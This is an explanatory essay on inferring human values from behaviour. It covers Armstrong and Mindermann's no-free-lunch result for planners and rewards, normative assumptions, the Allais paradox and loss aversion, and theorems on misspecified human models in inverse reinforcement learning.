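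These differences matter once an assistant chooses the food. If the sensible explanation is true, salad in both places is worth 1.3 in total. An assistant that believes the greedy explanation serves what the person already eats, which is worth 0.65. One that believes the anti-greedy explanation swaps the two meals, which is also worth 0.65. One that believes the indifferent explanation has no reason to serve one food rather than the other. One that believes the reversed explanation serves doughnuts in both places, for a total of 0, the worst possible result.

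### Why simplicity is not enough

Most people would dismiss the last four explanations as contrived. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The "no free lunch" theorems show that nobody can learn anything from data without prior assumptions. A general preference for simplicity is normally a strong enough assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it isn't enough to separate values from mistakes.

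They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more credence, typically by halving the credence for every extra bit. Every compatible pair predicts the policy perfectly, so any difference in credence between these pairs must come from the prior.

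The argument then builds the degenerate pairs out of the simplest compatible pair, whatever that may be:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function. The result is the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
2. Turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy. Attach a reward of zero everywhere. This is the indifferent pair.
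3. Alternatively, turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Attach the greedy planner, which needs only a short loop that compares the actions and keeps the best one. This is the greedy pair.
4. Put a minus sign in front of both halves of the greedy pair. This is the anti-greedy pair.

Each step adds a short piece of code that doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. In a made-up example where the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

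The length of the extra code depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these constructions, and the double minus sign that turns any pair into its reverse, each add at most c bits. They prove that in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are each at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They also prove that the complexity of any pair, including the sensible one, differs from that of its reverse by at most c bits.

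The choice of language can change the outcome. In a specially designed language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair took pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But a programmer would have to know the sensible pair before designing such a language. Ordinary languages can all express a loop, a minus sign and a function that ignores its input in a few characters.

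A more serious weakness is that a difference "within c bits" can still be a large difference in credence. If each extra bit halves the credence, a pair that is 20 bits longer starts about a million times less credible. The two propositions therefore show only that degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest pair, not that an observer with a simplicity prior would choose one. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the observer could still settle on it with great confidence.

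The reversed pair is harder to dismiss in this way, because it is not necessarily the longer of the two. Suppose the shortest program for someone's eating habits calculates how hungry they are and picks the action that most reduces their hunger. Read literally as a planner and a reward function, this program describes a person whose reward is hunger and whose planner fails to obtain it. A human reader knows that hunger is unpleasant and adds the missing minus sign. An observer who has only the program and a preference for shorter programs has no reason to add it, and might try to keep the person hungry.

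Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that adding a program's running time to its length doesn't help. The indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair runs the whole policy once for each available action, but a slightly modified greedy planner can detect that the reward function contains a policy and run it directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one half that is almost empty. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

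### The part that remains a conjecture

Occam's razor misleads the observer only if the sensible pair is also noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding that definition would already solve most of the problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail about errors. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can calculate how far the person's policy falls short of the best one, so the pair must determine the size of the error in every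 state, whereas in the greedy pair the shortfall is zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the policy doesn't determine this detail, because people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. Judgements also differ within a culture, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So a sensible pair seems to contain information about the person judging as well as the person being judged. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences, without finding one.

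These arguments don't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, because even if the pair is enormously complex, so is the policy. If people's behaviour comes from wants and a fallible process for pursuing them, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain exactly those parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would consist of that program plus some extra code.

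Physics offers a partial parallel. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with sensible laws and initial conditions, or with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The second description is only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the list, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of nature. The parallel is only partial because physicists can test their laws with new experiments, whereas all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in any experiment. They differ only in which parts of that behaviour they imply we should promote and which we should correct.

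The conjecture therefore depends on whether a short program could calculate, from a complete policy, how mistaken the person is in each state. If one could, the sensible pair is only slightly more complex than the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists, but the people who looked never had a complete policy to work from. Neither the theorem that any reward function fits any policy nor the problem of the missing minus sign depends on the answer.

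### Evidence from outside the record of choices

The proofs also apply to what people say, because speech is behaviour and a complete policy already includes every answer that a person would give to every question. Someone who says "I wish I didn't smoke" may be reporting a value, trying to please a doctor or repeating a habit of speech, and each reading has a compatible pair of planner and reward function.

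One could also examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a big hand, and has judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and each explains the call.

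Now suppose an observer can read the algorithm inside Alice's head. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both lead to the same choice, but the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob, so the algorithm can contain evidence about her values that her choice doesn't.

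That evidence depends on labels. The algorithm in the example has a variable named for the probability of winning, and an observer has to trust that it stands for that probability. Neurons have no such labels, so the observer would have to work out which brain activity represents an estimate and which represents a desire, which again requires assumptions about what estimates and desires look like. Steven Byrnes, discussing the problem with Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't be enough to identify a person's preferences without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

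People infer what others want every day, and they often agree. Almost everyone who watches a tourist pull hard at a door marked "push" concludes that the tourist wants to get in. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes this habit of inferring preferences from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. A person or assistant who wants to help someone needs a description of what that person prefers, and the description that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that best describes preferences.

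The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, because two observers with the same built-in assumptions would agree even if those assumptions were false. Shared assumptions may be enough for an engineer who wants an assistant to interpret people as other people do, but agreement among observers is only indirect evidence of what a person really values.

### Felt regret as a normative assumption

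Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra premises normative assumptions. A normative assumption favours one pair of planner and reward function over another that produces the same policy. An observer can build it into the prior, or apply it as an update after seeing certain behaviour. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong says these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, since no observation could show them to be true or false.

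His example is the assumption that felt regret, the emotion, carries accurate information about what someone values. A person has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. Afterwards they will say either that they are happy with it or that they are unhappy. This person says "happy" after receiving the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. Armstrong gives the reward function four constants:

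- α is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much more they like saying "happy" than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" if they received the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" if they received the iPhone.

He considers two planners, one perfectly rational and one perfectly anti-rational, which always does what the reward function ranks lowest. If the person is rational, saying "happy" after the sword must be worth at least as much as saying "unhappy", so β + γ ≥ 0. After the iPhone the opposite holds, so β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give:

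rational: γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

anti-rational: γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

Neither line contains α, because the gift came by chance, so the person made no choice that could reveal which one they preferred, and the observer treats their words only as sounds that they like or dislike making. The normative assumption lets the observer interpret the words, so if the person expresses felt regret about the iPhone, the observer concludes that they value the sword more. This adds α ≥ 0 to both lines.

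The preference between the gifts is now settled, but the person could still be anti-rational. With α = 1, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1, the person wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, by complaining if they get the sword and pretending to be pleased if they get the iPhone. Their planner always does the opposite of what they want, so they tell the truth without meaning to.

Armstrong suggests ruling this out by letting the person act before the gift arrives. If they try to obtain the sword and later say they are glad to have it, both behaviours fit a rational planner. Someone who is anti-rational only when talking could behave the same way, but that requires a more complicated planner with two separate modes. Once an assumption about felt regret links what people say to what they value, preferring simpler explanations becomes useful again, especially after many variations of the experiment.

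Armstrong admits that the assumption doesn't always hold. People express delight at presents from relatives when they feel none. Someone may complain about an iPhone because of an argument that has nothing to do with the phone. An observer therefore needs to know when expressions of regret are sincere, and a long list of exceptions removes much of the simplicity that made the assumption useful. An assistant guided only by felt regret might also try to prevent the feeling instead of giving people what they value.

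Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose the broader assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which is the resource rationality that Ho and Griffiths describe. This rules out an anti-rational planner, because working hard to achieve the worst result isn't a good use of either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the assumption may avoid the problem that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve. It also gives more weight to decisions made after long thought, which fits the common view that hasty choices reveal less about someone's values.

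Resource rationality rules out some explanations of a choice but still leaves more than one. If a shopper takes a phone contract that costs $20 more than necessary, they may not care about $20, or they may find comparing contracts more unpleasant than losing the money. Either explanation fits if the observer is free to assume how burdensome thinking is for the shopper. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered resource rationality, including a version in which biases were good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

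### Who decides that a departure is a mistake

Every normative assumption separates behaviour that an assistant should respect from behaviour that it should correct. In a second post, also headed *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that people make this distinction mainly by deciding what shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because people accept that the time of day can matter. But almost everyone considers it a bias to pay more for an object after hearing a large random number, because the number shouldn't matter.

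Armstrong then considers buyers who pay more after the seller compliments them than after the seller insults them, first in private and then with the encounter broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, in that something other than the product changes the price people will pay. Yet Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He judges them differently because he thinks people care about their dignity and reputation but not about random numbers.

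Economists have argued for decades over a case from the French economist Maurice Allais in which the line between values and mistakes is much less clear. It involves two choices, each with payoffs that depend on which ticket is drawn from an urn of 100. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million whatever the ticket, while option B pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. In the second choice, option C pays $1 million on eleven tickets and nothing on the rest, while option D pays $5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the rest. Many people choose A and D.

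No utility function can produce both choices. If u is the utility of each prize and u($0) = 0, choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and choosing D over C means the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom. Under this principle, a ticket that pays the same under either option shouldn't affect the decision. Both options pay $1 million on 89 of the tickets in the first choice and nothing on the same 89 in the second. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical.

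Savage himself broke the rule when Allais put such questions to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he changed his answer and said he had corrected an error, but Allais didn't think the first answer was an error. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant his example as a normative argument that expected utility theory was wrong about what a rational person may do, and that decision theorists only later treated it as evidence about how people behave.

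Slovic and Tversky tested which side people take once they understand the dispute. In 1974 they asked 29 people to make Allais's choices, showed them an argument for the opposite answer and let them choose again. Some changed their minds, but violating the axiom remained the most common response. The group was small and the prizes were imaginary. Nearly fifty years later, 147 people in Osnabrück took part in a similar experiment with real money. Before they read an argument, about 41% violated the axiom, in no consistent direction. The rate was still about 41% afterwards, but now 50 people violated it in the direction Allais defended and only 11 in the other. Among those who had followed the axiom at first, 36% switched to Allais's answer after reading his argument.

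Other evidence supports Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck reported in 2022 that 83% of participants wanted their choices to follow the sure-thing principle when they saw it as a general rule. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and the rest remained inconsistent. An observer who assumes that the axiom reveals people's true values will therefore be right about only some of them.

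As Hammond explains, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes a definition of rationality based on felt regret, under which breaking an axiom is irrational for people who would regret it once they understood what they had done. By this definition, Savage was irrational in Paris and Allais was rational, although they made the same choices. The test relies on what people say, so it brings back the difficulties of the sword and the iPhone. People may agree with an argument out of politeness, or stick to their choice because they didn't follow the argument.

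Bernheim and Rangel (2007, 2009) try to avoid judging what goes on in people's minds. They describe each choice by the options on offer and by its ancillary conditions, such as the order in which a menu lists the dishes, which shouldn't affect how good the options are. One option counts as better than another for a person if they never choose the second when the first is available, under any conditions. If someone takes the doughnut when it is next to the till and the salad when it isn't, the framework leaves the two unranked.

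This protects people against an observer with a mistaken theory of their errors, but it also leaves an assistant without guidance wherever choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard a choice when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Their earlier work on addiction gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by cars coming from the right, though nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. The patient who reads a positive mammogram as a 90% chance of cancer has also misunderstood the options.

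A mistake that someone makes under all conditions is harder to detect. If a person always chose the worse of two options, however they were presented, Bernheim and Rangel's framework would rank it as the better one. Their starting point, that consistent choice shows what is good for someone, is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, and it excludes the anti-rational planner.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a more ambitious practice, which they call preference purification. Economists who practise it try to reconstruct what a person would choose with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, and treat the result as the person's true preferences. IRL with a descriptive planner does much the same when it subtracts 1.5 from the doughnut's pull. Infante and colleagues object that removing errors of reasoning needn't remove the influence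 of context. Even a customer with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control might find the cake more tempting when it is at the front of the display. This customer knows where the cake is and what it will taste like, and wants it more when it is there, so taking it involves no false belief or faulty inference. Someone who calls it a mistake has assumed that a person's real preferences don't depend on the display, and Infante and colleagues find no support for that assumption in psychology.

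If they are right, the 1.5 may not measure an error. But accepting every influence as a value also causes problems. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the sales that they really like the product. A human or artificial shop assistant that controls the display could create the wishes it then claims to satisfy. Infante and colleagues' argument shows that context dependence isn't enough to prove a mistake, but not that every wish produced by a display deserves the same respect as one the person would defend.

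Many people who purify preferences use expected utility theory as the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether rationality requires anyone to follow it. The usual defence of the theory is that people who break its axioms can be led through trades that are sure to lose them money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same drink and less money. A similar argument applies to people who can't rank two options. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, someone is choosing between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. This person may swap the first life for the second, since they rank neither above the other, and then swap the second for a slightly worse version of the first.

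Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing work by Thornley and by Petersen, answer that such a person can avoid the loss without ranking everything, just by refusing any offer worse than something they have already turned down. This answer also matters for the other axioms, because the fullest version of the defence derives them using the claim that people must rank all options. A reader of Armstrong's second post raised a different doubt, that someone who enjoyed going round in circles might think the money well spent, so whether the circle is a loss again depends on what the person values.

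Expected utility theory places no limits on what people can value, so it can accommodate even behaviour that seems to violate it, if the outcomes are described in enough detail. If "nothing" and "nothing, after giving up a guaranteed million" count as different outcomes with different utilities, choosing both A and D can be consistent with maximising expected utility. Defenders of the theory can reject this description on the ground that only the money should matter, but that judgement about what people may care about doesn't follow from the axioms.

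### Loss aversion as a test case

Most of Bleichrodt and colleagues' students refused a coin toss to lose €10 or win €11. An observer can explain this loss aversion by putting a double weight on losses in either the planner or the reward function. Both explanations predict the same refusals, but they imply different actions for an assistant. If the weight is in the planner, the toss is worth €0.50 on average, refusing it is a mistake, and the assistant should accept such bets on the person's behalf. If the weight is in the reward function, the toss is worth −4.5 and the assistant should turn it down.

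The choice between them can be a matter of life and death. Doctors sometimes measure how bad an illness is by asking patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Suppose a patient would accept a 10% risk but no more. With full health worth 1 and death worth 0, expected utility theory puts life with the illness at 0.9. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed to correct such answers for the distortions in prospect theory, treating expected utility as the right standard for medical decisions. If the patient gives the loss of their present life λ times the weight of a gain in health, and weighs probabilities correctly, the value u of life with the illness satisfies:

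p × (1 − u) = λ × (1 − p) × u

Here p is the lowest chance of a cure that the patient would accept. With p = 0.9 and λ = 2.25, u is 0.8. The correction doubles the value of a cure, from 0.1 to 0.2. An assistant that applied it would recommend an operation with a 15% risk of death to a patient whose stated limit was 10%.

There are good reasons to think loss aversion is at least partly a mistake. It depends on how the options are described. More of the students took the safe option when the experimenters presented the same final amounts as including a loss. It also depends on how people group their decisions. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused to bet on a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but was willing to take a hundred such bets. People may also misjudge their own feelings. Kermer and colleagues found in 2006 that people expected losses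 in a gambling game to affect them more than gains of the same size, but those who lost felt less bad than they had expected.

There are also good reasons to respect loss aversion. Losing something can hurt more than failing to gain it, and a person who turns down a bet to avoid that feeling isn't confused. Kőszegi and Rabin's models include the pain of a loss in what people care about, as well as money. The patient who set the limit at 10% may have understood the question and may care more about keeping the life they have than about improving it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the students who took the safe option under both descriptions are better off with it, and the options remain unranked only for students whose choice changed with the wording.

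The answer could also lie in between. Suppose a loss really matters 1.3 times as much to someone as an equal gain, and they exaggerate this by a further factor of about 1.5 when they decide. The two factors multiply to 2, so this person makes the same choices as someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains and exaggerates nothing. Both are right to refuse the €10 toss, as is anyone whose true factor is above 1.1. Both also refuse a bet to lose €10 or win €15, but the person with a true factor of 1.3 is making a mistake. An observer can infer only the product of the two factors from their choices. Measurements like those of Kermer and colleagues could help to separate the factors, provided the observer assumes that losses should be weighed by how people feel after them.

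## Proofs about the cost of a wrong model of the chooser

An observer has to assume a planner, because choices alone can't reveal one. Even a carefully chosen planner will differ somewhat from how the person really decides. Researchers call this difference misspecification, and several have proved results about how far it can distort the inferred values. Their conclusions differ, mainly because some require the inferred values to be exactly right while others accept approximately right ones, and because they let the observer consider different sets of reward functions.

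### Better prediction and better values

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for an AI Alignment Forum series on value learning, argue that choosing a planner by how well it predicts what a person does can favour the wrong values. They describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who knows the goal and exactly how the work leads to it predicts all 100, but one who knows the goal and makes a few small mistakes about the work can easily get fewer than 99 right.

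Scoring the observers on probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If the first observer gives boring work a 99% chance every day, the probability of the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the observer who knows the goal gives a 94% chance to what the person does each day, the probability is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The false explanation fits better, even though it would lead an assistant to keep supplying boring work after a shortcut to the goal appeared.

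Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable objection that knowing the goal should allow finer predictions, such as which parts of the task the person does most carefully, and that these would eventually settle the question. But they point to a precedent in language modelling, where models built on the tree structure that linguistic theory assigns to sentences predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence. They suggest giving special weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as what happens on day 100.

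A better model of how the person plans can still help. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. An observer who assumes optimal choice with random noise is very confident after six days that finishing the task is worth less to her than the effort, because an optimal chooser would do it on the first day or never. When she does it on the ninth day, the observer's estimate returns to about where it started, since this observer can explain her behavior over the nine days only as a lot of noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing the task.

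### A nearly correct model with very wrong values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether moving the planner closer to the truth always brings the inferred values closer too. They measure the error in the planner with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a single situation, this is

D = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

p(a) is the probability that the chooser takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the assumed planner gives to that action. D is zero if p and q are equal for every action, and infinite if the chooser might take an action to which the assumed planner gives zero probability. If someone takes the doughnut on 70% of days and the assumed planner predicts 60%, D is 0.7 × ln(7/6) + 0.3 × ln(3/4), or about 0.02.

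Calculating q(a) requires giving the assumed planner the person's true reward function. This makes D different from an ordinary test of prediction, in which the observer can pick whatever values fit best. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks the patients understand the positive test can match their 85% acceptance rate exactly by inferring that the benefit of treatment is 29 times its burden. Given the true benefit, which is 3 times the burden, the same planner predicts that only 33% will accept, and D is 0.58. The observer can't calculate D from the choices alone, because doing so requires the values that the observer is trying to infer.

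The first theorem is negative. It applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. For any assumed planner, any record of choices and any positive number ε, however small, there is a possible chooser with these properties:

- The chooser's divergence from the assumed planner is below ε in every situation and for every candidate reward function.
- Each recorded action was the one this chooser was most likely to take.
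- The chooser's true reward function is very far from the one the observer infers.

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measure error by the squared distance between the true and inferred lists. According to the theorem, this error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate lists. That figure is too high in some cases. If θ is a single number between 0 and 1 and the observer infers 0.5, no candidate is more than 0.5 away, so the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the maximum. Even then, the inferred number can be wrong by half the range.

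Hong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a choice of one number between 0 and 1, such as a dial setting. θ, the setting the person likes best, is close to 0, but the person hugely overestimates the appeal of a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees a single choice, a setting of 1, and concludes that θ is about 1. The interval is so narrow that the person has only a minute chance of choosing a setting inside it, which keeps D small but also makes such a record very unlikely. The proof gives the chooser a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice.

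### When a small error in the model stays small

Their second theorem rules out such quirks and limits the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is now the average divergence over the situations the chooser actually encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity: the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ². Hong and colleagues require this of both the true planner and the assumed one. They also assume that an observer with the true planner would recover θ exactly, so the result does not cover cases where θ is unidentifiable.

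With unlimited data, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. The observer picks the θ that gives the record the highest average log-probability under the assumed planner. Because the curve bends, any θ at a distance d from this peak has an average at least (c/2)d² lower.
2. At the true θ, the assumed planner's average is lower than the true planner's average by exactly D.
3. No planner can have a higher average than the true one, so the peak is at most D above the value at the true θ. Therefore (c/2)d² ≤ D.

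If c = 0.5 and D = 0.02, the squared error is at most 2/0.5 × 0.02 = 0.08, so the error is at most about 0.28. Halving the limit on the error would require a divergence of 0.005, a quarter of the original.

In the doughnut example, let θ be the doughnut's value minus the salad's. Under the Boltzmann formula, the curve's sharpness at any point is β²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of taking the doughnut. With β = 2, this stays above 0.5 as long as P is between about 15% and 85%. Suppose the assumed planner, given the true θ, predicts the doughnut on 60% of days, but the person takes it on 70% because it is next to the till. The true θ is about 0.20 and the observer infers about 0.42, so the error is about 0.22, which is within the limit.

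The limit is much less useful when c is small. An observer who thinks that patients understand the positive test multiplies the benefit of treatment by 9.2%, so the assumed planner's choices hardly depend on the size of the benefit. The three steps above use the condition only for this planner, whose c is only about 0.001 if the observer considers benefits up to 30 times the burden. With D = 0.58, the squared error could be as high as 1,090, and the actual value is about 700. Even a divergence of 0.02 would allow an error of six times the burden.

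Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Roughly, it requires that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise never makes the action attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't send them back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample in a grid of nine squares. Moving up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person move up can't tell whether θ is 2 or 8, so a tiny error in the planner could switch the estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the theorem in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

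They also derived limits on D for two common biases. For a chooser who discounts the future too steeply,

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ( (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) )

where γ₁ is the assumed discount factor and γ₂ is the true one. The limit for a chooser with wrong beliefs about what actions lead to is similar, with the error in those beliefs in place of the difference between discount factors. Both limits shrink to zero as the bias disappears, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, D could be as high as 167. These formulas guarantee that a sufficiently small bias is harmless, but say little about biases of realistic size, which makes the experiments important.

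### Tests on grids and in a landing game

Hong and colleagues first tested simulated choosers on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, a waypoint was worth 1, and lava squares trapped the chooser and gave no reward. Moves went the wrong way 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and searched for it between 1 and 4. Some choosers underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed past the lava to the goal when stopping at the waypoint would have been safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. The observer assumed the choosers were noisy but unbiased. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

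The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the craft flew. The simulated pilots either misjudged how much power they needed to move sideways or had stopped training before they became skilled. The results followed the same pattern.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then changed the assumed policy in steps, from a near-optimal pilot's to the network's. The estimate of the pad's position improved at each step, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

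This result is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy. Each new model was a mixture containing more of the policy the observer was trying to match, whereas a psychologist who adds one bias to a planner may make the model less accurate by leaving out another bias that offsets the first. The observer also had to infer only one number and knew that the pilot wanted to land.

### Errors that the standard planners tolerate

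Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test, in which the observer has unlimited data and may consider any reward function that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. They ask which errors in the planner are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, while the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

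They apply both standards to three common planners: optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy. Under the last, the chooser maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The table shows what the true chooser must be like for the inference to succeed.

| Assumed planner | For the best policies to be right | For the whole ranking to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The chooser takes all the optimal actions and no others, exactly as assumed | No chooser is enough |
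| Boltzmann | In every state, the chooser takes each action sometimes and the best action most often | The chooser follows the Boltzmann formula, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some departures are harmless, but no simple description covers them | The chooser maximises causal entropy, with any weight on the bonus |

The optimal planner therefore tolerates no errors. The Boltzmann planner tolerates many, including systematic ones, as long as they never make a worse action more likely than the best one. If someone values the salad most and takes it on 50% of days, the observer will correctly rank it first, even if their choice on other days depends on what is next to the till. But if they take soup on 30% of days and the doughnut on 20%, despite liking the doughnut more than the soup, the observer will wrongly rank soup second, and an assistant using that ranking will bring soup when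 the salad has sold out.

Many departures that psychologists have measured don't meet even the weaker standard. The patients who misread the test usually accept treatment when refusing would be better for them, and some people take the doughnut on most days but value the salad more. In these cases the most common action isn't the best one, so inference with the Boltzmann planner gives the wrong option as best.

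### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about consequences

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for all three planners, an observer with the wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to infer the best policies correctly, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. For example, suppose an action comes with a loan that gives the person a reward of 9 now and takes away 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 later is equivalent to losing 9 now, so the loan is worth nothing overall and changes no decision. An observer who assumes 0.9 therefore can't distinguish a reward function that includes such loans from one that doesn't. But if the person's discount factor is 0.5, the loan is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and the best actions differ between the two reward functions.

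Wrong beliefs about consequences have a similar effect. A bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails is worth nothing if the coin is fair, so an observer who thinks it is fair can add the bet to a reward function without changing any prediction. But if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the bet is worth 2. The proof covers every planner whose choices depend only on the features of the reward function that affect its ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate expect this to include most natural planners. They found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Choosing it correctly would probably be hard, since the discount rates implied by the choices of Thaler's participants depended heavily on the delay.

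These results concern exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presume that a discount factor that is nearly right would lead to similar policies, but they do not analyse this case. The loan example shows that small errors can be harmful. A loan of 900 that costs 1,000 one step later is worth nothing at a discount factor of 0.9, but it is worth 10 at 0.89. If the observer puts no limit on the size of rewards, even a tiny error in the discount factor can hide a large mistake. Analysing small errors requires a measure of distance between reward functions instead of a yes-or-no test. Skalse and other colleagues proposed one called STARC, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continued this work.

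Skalse and Abate are less hopeful than Hong and colleagues partly because they count any difference in the best policies as a failure, however little reward it loses. The set of candidate reward functions matters at least as much. On the grids, the observer already knew the whole reward function except the value of one goal, so no hidden loan or bet could enter the estimate. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it then doesn't affect which policies are best. The favourable experiments therefore show that a nearly correct planner works when most of a person's values are already known. An assistant trying to learn a stranger's values is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe.

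A small error in θ doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Hong and colleagues explain that they measured the error in the reward function itself because, for any small error, some new environment could amplify it. An assistant that overvalues doughnuts by 0.22 does little harm at one lunch, but more if it orders food for a school every day.

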